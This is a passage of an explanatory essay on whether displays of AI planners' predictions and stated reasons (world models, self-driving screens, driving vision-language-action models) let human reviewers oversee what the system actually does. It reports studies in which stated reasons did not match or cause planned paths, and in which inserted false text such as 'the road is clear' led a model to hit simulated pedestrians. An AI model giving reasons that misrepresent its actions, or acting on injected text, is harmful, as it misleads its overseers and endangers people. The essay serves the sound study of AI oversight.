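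The line between these agents and planners isn't sharp. MuZero also has a policy network, which suggests moves to its search. He and colleagues cite earlier work in which searching at decision time improved little on the policy network in most domains, although their own agents did substantially better with search. Where search adds little, the system still has rollouts to display, but it might have acted the same way without them.

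Another difficulty is that MuZero's search scores a move by averaging values over many continuations in a branching tree, so no single continuation explains the choice. Guei and colleagues found that averaging helps in Go, probably because overestimates and underestimates partly cancel. They also found impossible positions in the Gomoku tree, including a stone on an occupied point and moves after the game had ended. The decoder rendered these positions as blurs, but the predicted values stayed accurate for up to ten steps after the game ended. A reviewer who saw one of those branches might reject a good move.

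The plan itself can also be an average. The V-JEPA 2 planner uses the cross-entropy method. In each of ten rounds it samples 800 candidates and averages the best ten, and it returns the final mean as the plan. Suppose a post is straight ahead, and five of the best ten candidates steer left (−1) while the other five steer right (+1). The mean is 0, which drives the robot into the post.

In practice, the search usually settles on one side after a few rounds. The planner can also guard against the problem by scoring the extra rollout that a preview of the mean requires, and withholding the plan if it scores much worse than the candidates it averages. The plan's selection then depends on the prediction that the reviewer sees.

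### Changing the prediction to see whether the action changes

The most direct way to test whether a preview is faithful is to alter the prediction and see whether the action changes. For a robot that derives its actions from a generated video, an engineer could record the planned action, edit the video to move the cup from the left side of the table to the right, and run the inverse model on the edited video. If the arm still reaches to the left, the video did not determine the action.

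When the evaluator scores latent states, editing the decoded image can't change the score, because the planner doesn't use the image. The engineer has to change the latent state instead. One test is to change it so that the cup disappears from the image, then check whether the score changes. Another is to look for changes to the latent state that leave the image the same. If one of them changes the score, the preview leaves out something the planner uses.

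In a related comparison, Assran and colleagues ran their world model twice with the same arm movements, once with the gripper closed around a cup and once with it open. In the decoded images, the cup moved with the closed gripper and stayed in place when the gripper was open. The images therefore respond sensibly to the actions, which is evidence that they reflect the world model's predictions. A test for faithfulness would instead check how the prediction affects the choice of action.

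Changing a prediction can leave the robot's action the same even when the prediction influences the choice. Suppose an engineer adds five minutes to the predicted time for the schoolyard route. The route's score rises from 6 to 11, still lower than the main road's 14, so the robot chooses the schoolyard as before. Adding nine minutes would raise the score to 15 and reverse the choice. Recording the scores as well as the action helps reviewers avoid concluding that the predicted time has no influence.

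A changed action is not conclusive either, because the planner may be reacting to an edited latent state unlike anything the world model produces, rather than to the missing cup. Even without this problem, a changed action shows only that the displayed feature has some influence on the choice, which may also depend on a feature that nobody thought to alter. The edit also does not test whether the prediction will come true.

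### Checking a decoder against real frames

Defenders of decoded previews can reply that engineers can test a decoder by encoding a real frame, decoding it, and comparing the result with the original. If the decoder accurately reproduces thousands of frames it wasn't trained on, it would be unreasonable to distrust every picture it produces just because the planner doesn't use them.

Assran and colleagues compared frames from a real robot trajectory with frames decoded from their encodings. The decoded frames kept the important parts of the scene but blurred the background. They then decoded the world model's rollout of the same actions. The cup ended up slightly too low, which they attributed to accumulated errors in the world model. It is sensible to make both comparisons, because the first measures only the decoder's errors and the second also includes prediction errors.

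This is good evidence for situations that resemble the test footage, provided that the engineer checks the important objects as well as the average error, because a decoder can lose the ball in Breakout and still have a very low average error. The evidence is much weaker for states far from the data. Guei and colleagues tried their decoder on game states from the beginning of training, which the finished agent no longer visited. Stones appeared in the wrong places on the boards, and bricks, ghosts and balls became blurry or disappeared. A planner's search can go even further from the data, to states that have never occurred and so have no real frames for comparison.

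The engineer can also check the preview without real frames by re-encoding each candidate's decoded picture, scoring the result, and seeing whether the candidates keep their order. If they do, the picture probably contains most of what the choice depends on. If the order changes, either the picture has lost something important or the encoder works poorly on blurry images, and either way the reviewer has reason to be cautious.

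The more thorough solution is to make the evaluator score the pictures, as Cui and colleagues do. Their system takes about one second per candidate. At that speed, the 8,000 rollouts V-JEPA 2 uses to choose a single action would take more than two hours. A planner could instead search through latent states as usual and use pictures only to rank the last dozen candidates, which would take around 12 seconds. The final choice would then depend on images the reviewer can see, although the reviewer still would not see why the planner discarded the earlier candidates.

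## Planned paths and stated reasons in self-driving cars

The screen in a self-driving car is probably the most familiar preview of an AI planner's predictions. It typically shows the car's planned path as a line, detected vehicles and pedestrians as boxes, and their predicted movements as arrows. Some research systems also give a reason in words, such as "slowing for the pedestrian at the crossing".

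Viewers can read the layers together as a single explanation, that the car will slow down because a pedestrian is about to cross, but the software may compute each layer separately. The line is usually the planner's own output, and it previews the path faithfully if the screen draws the same positions that the steering and brakes will follow. The boxes, arrows and words faithfully explain the planner's choice only if that choice depends on them.

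Suppose the car has simply learned to slow down at every marked crossing. When a pedestrian is at one, every layer of the display is correct, and a passenger would assume that the car is braking for the pedestrian. The passenger will then expect it to brake in the next street too, where someone steps into the road with no marked crossing.

### Detected objects and the cost of a path

In a conventional design, separate programs detect objects, predict their movements and plan a path, and the planner receives the detections as input. Newer *end-to-end* designs train one network to turn sensor data into a path. Motzkus and Bernhard (2026), in *Driving the Wrong Way*, point out that engineers then lose the clear interfaces where they used to test each part.

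Zeng, Luo and colleagues (2019) tried to keep some of the workings visible in *End-to-end Interpretable Neural Motion Planner*. Their network takes laser scans and a detailed map. It outputs detected road users with their predicted movements, and also a *cost volume*, which assigns a cost to every position the car could occupy at each moment of the next few seconds. The planner samples many physically possible paths, adds up the costs along each one, and picks the path $\tau$ with the lowest total:

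$$C(\tau) = \sum_t c_t(x_t, y_t).$$

A map of these costs is a faithful preview, because the planner adds up the same numbers. The detection boxes are less reliable, because the network computes detections and costs from shared internal features rather than computing the costs from the boxes. Training on both tasks makes it likely, but not certain, that a pedestrian's box will sit on a patch of high cost. A reviewer who saw the boxes drawn over the cost map could at least spot a pedestrian standing in a low-cost area.

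Later designs such as UniAD and VAD connect the layers more closely. In VAD, the planner works from the internal vectors that also produce the displayed objects and map. *CausalVAD* (Tang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) argues that sharing these vectors still doesn't make the displayed objects the cause of the plan. If other cars in the training data brake mostly at intersections, the network may learn to slow down at intersections instead of for braking cars, and the boxes on the screen would look the same in either case. A network that had learned this would slow at an empty intersection and react sluggishly to a braking car elsewhere.

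Erasing objects from a driving model's camera images can show which ones affect its planned path. In *What Do They See?*, Panda, Maia and colleagues (2026) tested Nvidia's Alpamayo 1 on front-camera images from 210 scenes, using an image generator to remove the detected objects one at a time and measuring how far the path moved. Removing a red traffic light moved the average path by 0.76 metres, against 0.23 for a green one, which seems sensible, but in one scene the most influential object was a tennis racket. When they repeated the experiment with different random seeds, only about 40% of the three most influential objects in a scene stayed in the top three.

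The conditions were unusual, since the model received a single still image with every other camera blanked, and the paper is a draft with placeholders for some results. Even so, I would be wary of a display that highlights "the object the car is reacting to", because it might highlight a different object if the software ran again.

Some end-to-end planners compute scores that would be better to display. For each possible path, they predict whether the car will avoid collisions, stay on the road, obey traffic lights and make progress. Motzkus and Bernhard split the internal vector just before this scoring step into separate features and suppressed some that they had linked to mistakes. Driving performance improved, so those features did influence the choice of path. A screen could show the predicted scores, so that a reviewer could see when the planner had picked a path despite a poor score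 for the traffic light.

### Training with and without reasons

A *vision-language-action model* takes camera images and text, writes reasoning about the scene, and then outputs a path. This order doesn't show that the reasoning caused the path.

Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, tested this by training versions of the same 7-billion-parameter model with different parts of the training examples left out. They built about 50,000 examples from recordings of human drivers. Each example had camera images, a written explanation and the path the driver took. It also had what they call priors, a text giving the car's current motion, recent positions and navigation goal.

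The table gives scores out of 100 over a three-second horizon. The open-loop score compares the planned path with the human driver's. For the closed-loop score, the model drives in a simulation where the other road users replay their recorded movements.

| Trained with | Open-loop | Closed-loop | Collisions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Images, priors and reasoning | 92.56 | 92.38 | 2.15% |
| Images and priors | 92.58 | 92.60 | 2.55% |
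| Priors only | 92.92 | 92.54 | 2.45% |
| Images and reasoning | 54.56 | 79.19 | 6.58% |

Learning to give reasons made almost no difference to the planned paths, but removing the priors made them far worse. Song and colleagues conclude that the reasoning is a by-product of training and that the path comes mainly from the priors.

In the third row, however, a model without visual input performs as well as one with it, presumably because a car usually does much the same thing in the next three seconds as it did in the last three. Song and colleagues say this reflects a weakness of the benchmark. If removing visual input does not hurt performance, the benchmark is a poor test of whether reasoning helps.

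The way the explanations were produced may also have contributed. GPT-4.1 wrote them after seeing the path that the human driver later took, with instructions not to reveal this. A model trained on these texts learns to write explanations that fit a path, which is different from working out a path from an explanation.

Another of their experiments is more worrying for a reviewer. They mirrored the sideways part of the recorded history given to a model with reasoning, so that a recent drift to the left became a drift to the right. The planned manoeuvre also reversed, but in every sample they inspected, the stated reason still supported the original direction. A reviewer who read only the reason would have approved a turn the wrong way, even though the planned path on the screen would have shown the turn correctly.

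### Editing the reason to see whether the path moves

Manalu, Wazir and colleagues object in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) that comparing differently trained models cannot show whether a particular model uses the reasoning it writes. Similarly, if two pupils get the same marks, one working on paper and the other in her head, we can't tell from the marks whether the first pupil needs the paper.

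They therefore edited the reasoning of four driving models and measured how far the path moved:

1. The model writes its reasoning for a scene and produces a path.
2. The researchers replace the reasoning with an edited version, and the same model produces a new path for the same scene.
3. They repeat this with a paraphrase that keeps the original meaning.
4. They measure how far each new path is from the original, averaged over its points, and subtract the paraphrase's effect from the edit's.

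$$\Delta = D(a_{\text{edit}}, a_{\text{own}}) - D(a_{\text{para}}, a_{\text{own}})$$

Here $a_{\text{own}}$ is the path that follows the model's own reasoning, and $D$ is the average distance between two paths. The subtraction is needed because these models can react to any change of wording. If an edit moves the path by 0.5 metres and a harmless paraphrase moves it by 0.4, only 0.1 metres can be attributed to the change of meaning.

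Two of the edits remove the content, either by deleting the text or by replacing it with meaningless filler of the same length. The other three change the decision by swapping in one from another scene, rewriting it (so that "nudge left" becomes "nudge right"), or negating it with a fixed template. For comparison, Manalu and colleagues also measured how far the path moves when they blank the cameras. All the figures are in metres.

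| Model and dataset | Deleted | Filler | Swapped | Rewritten | Negated | Cameras blanked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 0.450 | 0.393 | 0.012 | 0.196 | 0.016 | 2.37 |
| ORION, DriveLM | 0.178 | 0.194 | 0.022 | −0.018 | 0.107 | 2.41 |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.667 | 0.440 | 0.112 | 0.261 | 0.037 | 2.58 |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.219 | 0.027 | 0.070 | 0.483 | 0.101 | 3.24 |
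| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.005 | 0.098 | 0.475 | 0.639 | 0.600 | 3.28 |

AutoVLA and ORION need some text, but its content has little effect on the paths they plan. Rewriting ORION's decision had no more effect than paraphrasing it. By contrast, all three changes of meaning moved Alpamayo-1.5's path by around half a metre or more.

Manalu and colleagues call the coupling weak because even the largest effect of a changed decision, Alpamayo-1.5's 0.639 metres, is only 19% of the effect of blanking that model's cameras. That is a severe yardstick. The same edit moved the end of Alpamayo-1.5's path by 2.09 metres on average, and two metres sideways would put a car partly in the next lane. (Some of that distance may be along the road, which would only mean arriving a little earlier or later.)

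Deleting Alpamayo-1.5's reasoning had almost no more effect on its planned path than paraphrasing it. Perhaps the images usually lead the model to the same path with or without the reasoning, but false reasoning can still lead it to a different one.

This method answers the objection about the pupils, because the model and the scene stay the same and only the text changes. Song and colleagues' paper does include a swap of this kind, although Manalu and colleagues say it has none. Replacing the decision in a model's reasoning with an incompatible one from another scene lowered its open-loop score only from 92.56 to 92.39. But the score is a less sensitive measure than the change in the path, since two very different paths can score equally well. The swap also had no paraphrase control.

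Neither study establishes how much a model relies on its reasoning when the reasoning is true. An edited reason usually contradicts the images, and a car should ignore the words "the path ahead is clear" when its cameras show a lorry. A model may therefore respond little to false reasons but rely more on true ones. Both studies also report averages over many scenes, most of them presumably uneventful, while a reviewer's approval matters most in the eventful ones.

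### Reasons that match the path without causing it

A reviewer might try the simpler check of comparing the stated direction with the planned path. Manalu and colleagues counted how often a model's path ended on the side, left or right, given in its text. AutoVLA's path did so in 187 of 202 scenes on DriveLM. Alpamayo-1.5's did so in only 71 of 155, slightly worse than chance.

AutoVLA therefore does better on the check than Alpamayo-1.5, even though its path depends far less on its text. AutoVLA's text and path probably agree because both come from the same images and instructions. The Alpamayo-1.5 figure may also slightly understate how well its reasons match its path. The reasons often describe small movements, such as nudging left around a parked truck, and a car that nudges left on a right-hand bend still finishes to the right of where it started.

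Manalu and colleagues also erased the object each model had named in its reasoning. The new reasoning never mentioned the missing object, so it does depend on the camera input. But the new path did not always match the new reasoning. The researchers give examples of this mismatch but don't report how often it occurred.

Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *VLADriveBench*, found the same split between agreement and influence in a driving simulator. ORION's words and actions agreed more often than those of the other two models they tested. When they inserted a passage of ORION's own reasoning that had made it brake, the distance it planned to travel over three seconds shrank by 0.437 metres on average. The same passage with its words shuffled into nonsense shortened the distance by 0.429 metres. Repeating the word "depicts" nearly doubled the effect, and a hand-written instruction to accelerate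 made ORION brake.

Alpamayo-1.5 responded to the meaning of the text. Text about a car ahead shortened the model's planned path, and text telling it to accelerate lengthened the path. Nguyen and colleagues then put obstacles on the simulated road and repeatedly inserted the false claim that the road was clear. The model always stopped without this claim, but with it the car hit a pedestrian standing near the kerb in all four trials and a pedestrian in the middle of the road in three out of four. It still stopped for a car blocking the lane.

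So a stated reason that influences the path is more useful to a reviewer and more dangerous when it is wrong. The figures for Alpamayo are probably too high for ordinary driving, because Nvidia trained it on real footage and the unfamiliar look of the simulator may have made it rely more on the text. The results for ORION don't have this problem, because its training data came from the same simulator.

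Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CausalDriveBench*, report the opposite for Alpamayo-1.5, whose path stayed the same when they inserted contradictory reasons. But they tested only one scene, and a single scene with an obvious obstacle could easily give that result. They also found almost no correlation (−0.1) between how well 13 models answered questions about causes in a scene and how large their path errors were. With so few models, a true correlation anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.5 would fit the data, so this is weak evidence that the two skills are unrelated.

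A planner's stated reasons may be useful as a warning even if they don't cause its planned path. In *Drive the Thoughts* (2026), Priyadershi and Frtunikj disturbed the sensor inputs of Alpamayo-R1. Its planned path changed 5.3 times as much when its stated reason also changed. A stronger disturbance could have changed both, so this doesn't show that the reason changed the path. But a sudden change in the stated reason would still be a good time to check the planned path closely.

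A firmer solution is to make the stated decision binding. If the car announces that it will stop, a separate program could reject every path that doesn't stop, so the announcement would help determine the path. *Commit2Drive* (2026) notes that driving models mostly rely on training data and rewards to encourage agreement between stated decisions and paths, and that guarantees come mainly from rule-based programs outside these models. The guarantee would still cover only the decision to stop, not the reason given for it.

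### Moving displays and stopped cars

Most driving displays are for monitoring, however faithful they are. The simulated cars in Nguyen and colleagues' tests took ten control steps a second at up to 8.5 metres per second. If the screen draws a new path at each step, a passenger who needs one second to notice a mistake is objecting to a path that the car replaced about ten updates ago. In that second the car has travelled up to 8.5 metres, and it carries on if the passenger does nothing.

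A car in moving traffic cannot wait for a person to approve its path, but human approval can work when the car has already stopped because its planner has low confidence in what to do next.

Driverless taxi companies use remote workers for such cases. Waymo, which runs taxis in several American cities, described its system, called fleet response, in a 2024 article. A car in a confusing situation can send a question to a remote worker, who looks at its camera feeds. The worker can report that a lane is closed, tell the car to use a particular lane, or propose a path. Waymo says the car does not rely solely on this advice and remains in control of the driving.

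This is only partly an approval gate. A worker who confirms that a lane is closed is approving a fact, and may never review the path the car then plans. When the worker proposes a path, the car's software reviews it.

The person can also be wrong. In March 2024, Forbes reported that a Waymo car in San Francisco had run a red light that January after a remote worker gave it an incorrect instruction. A moped rider entering the junction braked and fell. The worker also had to check the light, because a line drawn across a junction looks the same whether the light is red or green, and even a perfectly accurate picture of the path would not have revealed the mistake.

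## Whether the approved plan is the one carried out

Even when a reviewer approves an accurate preview of a good plan, the agent may do something else. Many planners keep planning while the agent acts, so they may replace the displayed plan within a fraction of a second. Replanning is usually sensible because later plans use newer information, but it means the reviewer has approved very little of what the agent does.

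### Fifty plans in five seconds

Engineers call the usual arrangement *model predictive control*. Suppose a car plans five seconds ahead and replans every tenth of a second:

1. The planner observes the road and picks a path for the next five seconds.
2. The car follows the first tenth of a second of that path.
3. The planner observes the road again and picks a new five-second path from the car's new position.
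4. The car drops the remaining 4.9 seconds of the old path and returns to step 2 with the new one.

If a plan covers $H$ seconds and the agent replans every $\Delta$ seconds, the agent carries out this fraction of each plan:

$$\frac{\Delta}{H} = \frac{0.1}{5} = 2\%.$$

The other 98% of the displayed path is provisional. After five seconds, the car has followed the beginnings of 50 plans, only one of which the reviewer approved.

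These numbers are realistic. *CarPlanner* (2025) describes tests in nuPlan, a driving simulator that requires a new plan ten times a second for 15 seconds, or 150 plans per drive. In the robot simulator of *Slow Brain, Fast Planner* (2026), a new plan replaces each four-second plan after 0.2 seconds, so the robot carries out 5% of each plan. Rahtz and colleagues' apple-collecting agent executed half of each plan, an unusually large share.

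### How much one plan differs from the next

Replanning would matter less if each new plan continued the old one. Some planners make this more likely. Alrasheed and colleagues' planner, for example, starts each search from its previous solution, moved forward by one step.

Song, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Shake the Wheel*, measured how far successive plans differ over the period they both cover. In scenes with turns, the plans of a driving system called SparseDrive differed by 2.31 metres over a five-second horizon, which is more than the width of most cars. Over one second, the difference was 0.34 metres in a version that planned three seconds ahead. So the part of the path the car is about to follow is fairly stable, but the far end, which shows the reviewer where the car is going, changes more from one plan to the next.

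Their system, MomAD, first picks the candidate closest to its previous path and then refines it, which reduced the five-second figure to 1.58 metres. Across all scenes in the same dataset, MomAD's figure was 1.45 metres, and *ActWorld-JEPA* (2026) reports 1.31 metres for a newer system.

Even if each new path stays close to the previous one, the car can gradually drift from the path the reviewer approved. If each replan can shift the path by 5 centimetres, fifty replans can move it 2.5 metres without any single change that looks suspicious. A program that checks for drift has to compare each new path with the approved one.

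A planner can improve overall while its successive plans become less consistent. In *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration*, Rao, Tang and colleagues (2026) added about 129,000 simulated scenes to their planner's training. Its overall score on a difficult test rose from 50.8 to 56.1, but its score for consistency between successive plans fell from 70.6 to 32.3 on the part of the test with rendered follow-up scenes. *DriveVLA-M0* (2026) describes the consistency score as a pass-or-fail check on differences in acceleration and jerk (how quickly acceleration changes). A low score can therefore mean uneven braking rather than a new route. Rao and colleagues point out that each plan is evaluated separately during training, so the training does nothing to make successive plans agree.

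### Holding the agent to the plan

The obvious solution is to forbid replanning. The agent then carries out the actions that the reviewer approved, but small prediction errors accumulate, because the world model uses each predicted state to predict the next. Suppose each step adds an error $\varepsilon$ and multiplies the existing error by $L$. After $n$ steps the error is

$$e_n = \varepsilon\,(1 + L + L^2 + \dots + L^{n-1}).$$

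With $\varepsilon = 1$ centimetre and $L = 1.1$, the error is 6 centimetres after five steps and 1.6 metres after thirty. If $L$ is below 1, the error levels off, as when a funnel guides balls from slightly different starting points to the same spot. A new observation removes most of the accumulated error, which is a major reason to replan.

Alrasheed and colleagues tested how much new observations help on their sixteen robot-arm tasks, with twenty attempts at each. The planner received a picture of the completed task. In one version, it observed the scene after every step and planned again. In the other, which they call pure imagination, it received only the first observation and then planned from its own predicted states. The second version still replans, but it receives no new observations after the start, so it could in principle compute every action in advance and show the whole sequence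 to a reviewer.

| Rollout length | Pure imagination | Replanning from new observations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 steps | 23% | 30% |
| 30 steps | 36% | 52% |

New observations raised the success rate by less than 8 percentage points with the short rollout and by about 16 with the long one. Holding an agent to its original predictions therefore reduced success more for the better planner. Replanning couldn't help much with the short rollout because the goal usually lay too far beyond its end.

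The longer rollout improved pure imagination overall because it could reach the goal, even though errors had more time to build up. It also required six times as much rollout computation, and success at closing a door fell from 85% to 35%.

A compromise is to let the agent observe and replan every few steps, with a person approving each new plan. Alrasheed and colleagues tested different intervals between observations on four tasks similar to the training tasks, with nearby targets taken from an expert's demonstration. Success stayed above 90% for up to ten steps without a new observation, but the planner failed at 25 steps. An expert needs 16 to 53 steps for the sixteen main tasks, so approval every ten steps would require two to six approvals per task. That seems practical for a robot arm that can safely pause.

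Replanning less often sometimes works better. In *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (2023), one simulated driver's realism score fell from 0.575 to 0.338 when it replanned ten times a second instead of twice. In *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (2026), a model whose training included the consequences of its own driving had its lowest collision rate, 2.00%, when it replanned once a second. At the other intervals, the rate ranged from 2.06% to 3.10%. A car that replans once a second carries out 20% of a five-second plan, but a second is still too short for a person to approve each plan.

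*ParallelWorld* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system slow enough for a reviewer to keep up with. A planner proposes high-level actions for a simulated robot arm, an image generator draws the predicted result of each, and another model selects the promising branches. The system predicts a whole trajectory but executes only the first action, then observes the result and predicts again. Chen and colleagues chose this design because the later predicted states may become increasingly inaccurate.

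On three tasks, the planner took an average of 40 minutes per attempt and succeeded in 73% of attempts, compared with 7 minutes and 23% for a system that acted without predicting the results. The planner is slow enough that a person could approve every action with little extra delay. The rest of the predicted trajectory would help explain the first action, but the reviewer should not assume the planner will follow it.

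### A harmful branch with a 10% probability

Even if an agent never replans, the outcome can differ from the rollout shown to the reviewer. That rollout is usually either one sample from the possible futures or some kind of average, which may not match any of them.

Other people also react to the agent. A driver may slow down only because the delivery robot has moved towards the kerb, and a prediction that ignores this reaction will be wrong. Rao and colleagues scored alternative paths against recorded traffic, which moves the same way whatever the car does, and list this as a limitation.

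Suppose the delivery robot reaches a side street with no traffic lights while a car is approaching. If the robot sets off now, there is a 90% chance that the driver slows down and a 10% chance that the driver doesn't notice and hits it. Let a safe crossing cost 0, waiting for the car to pass cost 1, and a collision cost 100. A planner that scores only the likeliest future compares 0 with 1 and crosses immediately. A planner that weighs both branches gets

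$$0.9 \times 0 + 0.1 \times 100 = 10,$$

which is worse than 1, so it waits.

The first planner's preview shows an uneventful crossing. The preview is faithful, and the world model correctly predicts that this is the most likely outcome, so the reviewer approves. But each crossing has a 10% chance of collision, so the chance of at least one collision over ten crossings is $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or about 65%.

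If the reviewer sees five random futures, all five miss the collision 59% of the time. The reviewer needs 22 samples for a 90% chance of seeing it at least once, and 230 if the branch has a 1% probability. Searching for the most harmful plausible future and showing it next to the most likely one would be better.

Replanning can help if the car doesn't slow down. If the robot notices this at the kerb, it can wait, but noticing halfway across may be too late. The reviewer therefore needs to know when the robot will find out that the car isn't slowing, and what it will do then.

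### Approving contingency plans

In a *contingency plan*, later actions depend on what the agent observes. *Contingencies from Observations* (Rhinehart, He and colleagues, 2021) contrasts this with a fixed list of actions and reports that planners without contingencies failed on its simulated encounters with other road users.

*RACP* (2024) describes a version for cars. The plan $\tau$ has one shared opening, up to a branching time $t_b$, and then a separate continuation for each possible intention $\lambda$ of the other driver. The planner minimises

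$$J_{\text{shared}}(\tau_{0:t_b}) + \sum_{\lambda} p(\lambda)\, J_{\text{conting}}(\tau_{t_b:T}, \lambda),$$

where the two $J$ terms are the costs of the opening and of a continuation, and $p(\lambda)$ is the probability of each intention. *CoPlanner* (2025) uses a similar structure but samples several possible openings and several continuations for each.

The delivery robot's two branches are the same until it reaches the kerb. It then crosses if the car slows down and waits if it doesn't, and the reviewer can approve both branches. The unlikely branch has a small weight in the formula, but the preview can show both equally prominently.

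This approach assumes the robot has determined the other driver's intention by the branching time. If the driver slows down and then accelerates, the robot would still be in the road. The plan also covers only events that a person or model specified in advance.

The number of futures to review can grow quickly. Suppose a reviewer takes 15 seconds to judge one future, and the robot's 11-minute journey has five places where events could go either of two ways. That makes 32 complete futures, which take 8 minutes to review. If what happens at one place doesn't affect the others, the reviewer can judge the ten branches separately, which takes two and a half minutes.

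### Approving limits instead of a path

The reviewer could also approve a set of limits and let the robot replan within them. For the main road, the limits might be to stay on the pavement, cross only at a green light, keep below 6 kilometres an hour and stay at least a metre from people. A program checks every new plan against these limits before the robot uses it. Staying out of the schoolyard, which the reviewer rejected, can become another limit. Engineers who send a route to a Mars rover also have to allow for the rover departing from it.

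Limits are harder to judge than a path because the reviewer has to consider everything they permit. If the approved area includes a bus stop and no limit concerns people, the robot may push through the queue. A program could help by searching for the permitted plan that passes closest to people and showing it to the reviewer.

The checking program also needs a margin for prediction errors. If the robot can drift 20 centimetres from its predicted position between observations, the planned path should stay at least 20 centimetres inside the boundary. In the earlier example, the error would be 1.6 metres after thirty steps without observations, and a margin that wide on both sides would leave no room on a two-metre pavement. Under suitable assumptions, researchers can prove how far ahead an agent can plan safely.

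Writing and checking the limits might take a reviewer a minute per journey. Reusing them would take almost no time, but then nobody would notice that today's journey passes the school at half past ten.

### Asking again when something changes

If the robot replans ten times a second, it makes 6,600 plans in an 11-minute journey. Reviewing each for 15 seconds would take 27.5 hours, so the robot has to limit new requests for approval to when something important changes.

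One trigger for another human review is a difference between the predicted and observed states, such as a locked gate or a crossing light that turns red early. Another is a difference between the new plan and the approved one. Comparing the plans is useful because a planner that samples candidates at random can change its path even when nothing outside has changed. The state comparison is also useful, since an unchanged path can become unacceptable when a crowd gathers on it.

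The tolerance is hard to set. Successive SparseDrive plans differed by 2.31 metres over five seconds in turns, so a one-metre tolerance at that distance would produce frequent requests for approval. A tolerance that widens with distance would reduce the interruptions but would also make approval of the distant part of the path less meaningful.

Neither trigger works if the agent's model doesn't represent the change, as when a value-equivalent model leaves out crowds. A separate detector for people could raise the alarm instead.

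If the robot requests permission four times per journey and each answer takes 15 seconds, the reviewer spends one minute on an 11-minute journey. One person could then serve at most eleven robots, and fewer in practice, because requests would sometimes overlap and leave some robots waiting. The delivery robot should request permission at the kerb, where it can wait safely, because stopping halfway across the road could be more dangerous than finishing the crossing.

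## Why the chosen plan tends to look better than it turns out

A delivery robot's journey will tend to go worse than predicted, even if the preview shows the planner's own prediction, the robot follows the approved route exactly, and the world model is right on average about every route. This is because the planner chooses the route with the best prediction, and a prediction can be the best partly because its error makes the route look better than it is.

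Two routes are enough to show this. Both really take 10 minutes, and for each the world model is equally likely to predict 8 minutes or 12. The planner picks the route with the lower prediction. There is a 75% chance that at least one prediction is 8, so the average predicted time for the chosen route is

$$0.75 \times 8 + 0.25 \times 12 = 9 \text{ minutes},$$

and the parcel arrives a minute later than predicted on average. The example follows one from Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, who gave the effect its name. They were writing about decision analysis, in which a company might estimate the value of several ways to develop an oil field and choose the highest.

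The effect depends on the errors differing between candidates. If one mistaken assumption about the robot's speed makes both predictions 8 or both 12, the chosen route's prediction averages 10, and there is no gap between prediction and outcome on average. The last candidates in a cross-entropy search are nearly the same plan and share most of their errors, so 9,000 rollouts give far fewer than 9,000 separate chances for an error to make a plan look too good. But the candidates differed more in earlier rounds, and the search may have settled on this part of the map because the shared error makes plans there look too good.

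### The optimizer's curse

Let $v_i$ be the true value of candidate $i$ and $\hat{v}_i$ the planner's estimate of it, with higher values better. Assume that each estimate is right on average. Let $c$ be the candidate the planner chooses, which has the highest estimate, and let $b$ be the candidate that is truly best. Then

$$\hat{v}_c - v_c \;\ge\; \hat{v}_c - v_b \;\ge\; \hat{v}_b - v_b.$$

The left inequality holds because no candidate has a higher true value than $b$, and the right one because no candidate has a higher estimate than $c$. The last term averages zero because the errors don't affect which candidate is $b$. The overestimate of the chosen plan, $\hat{v}_c - v_c$, therefore averages zero or more. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives this proof, which holds whatever the shape of the error distribution.

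Finding the size of the overestimate takes more assumptions. Suppose the true values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and each estimate adds an independent normal error with the same mean and standard deviation. The estimates then have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$. If $m_n$ is the average highest value among $n$ draws from a standard normal distribution, the winner's estimate averages $\sqrt{2}\,m_n$. True values and errors vary equally, so on average half of any estimate is true value and half is error:

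$$\mathbb{E}[\,v \mid \hat{v}\,] = \tfrac{1}{2}\hat{v}.$$

The table shows the averages for searches of different sizes. The last column shows what a planner with perfect predictions would achieve.

| Candidates | Winner's predicted value | Winner's true value | True value of the best candidate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

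A larger search finds a better plan but overestimates its result by more. Someone who cares only about results should prefer the planner with 1,000 candidates, even though its predictions are too high by 2.29.

The overestimate is smaller when one candidate is clearly better than the others, because luck then rarely decides the winner. Smith and Winkler simulated three options whose value estimates had errors with a standard deviation of 1. When the true values were equal, the winner's estimate was 0.85 too high on average. When they were one unit apart, the best option won 73% of the time and the average overestimate was 0.54. Smith and Winkler had originally reported 0.22 for the second case because of a simulation mistake, which they corrected in 2007. The overestimate therefore shrinks more slowly, as the gap between options grows, than their original result suggested.

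A learned evaluator can be too optimistic before the planner searches at all. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, describes this problem in Q-learning, which estimates a state's value from the action that looks best there. In its example, an agent can stop with a reward of 0 or move on to a state with many possible actions, each of which gives a reward that averages −0.1 but varies a lot. A few of those actions have given high rewards by chance, so the agent moves on. In *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026), planners that searched in different ways all overpredicted by similar amounts, so overestimates of this kind may have little to do with the planner's search.

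### Shrinking the prediction

In the table, halving the winner's predicted value gives exactly its average true value. More generally, suppose the true values have mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma_v^2$, and the errors have variance $\sigma_e^2$. The corrected estimate is

$$\tilde{v} = \mu + \frac{\sigma_v^2}{\sigma_v^2 + \sigma_e^2}\,(\hat{v} - \mu).$$

This is called *shrinkage* because it pulls every estimate towards the mean. Smith and Winkler recommend it as a way to treat estimates sceptically, and it removes the expected disappointment completely if the assumptions are right.

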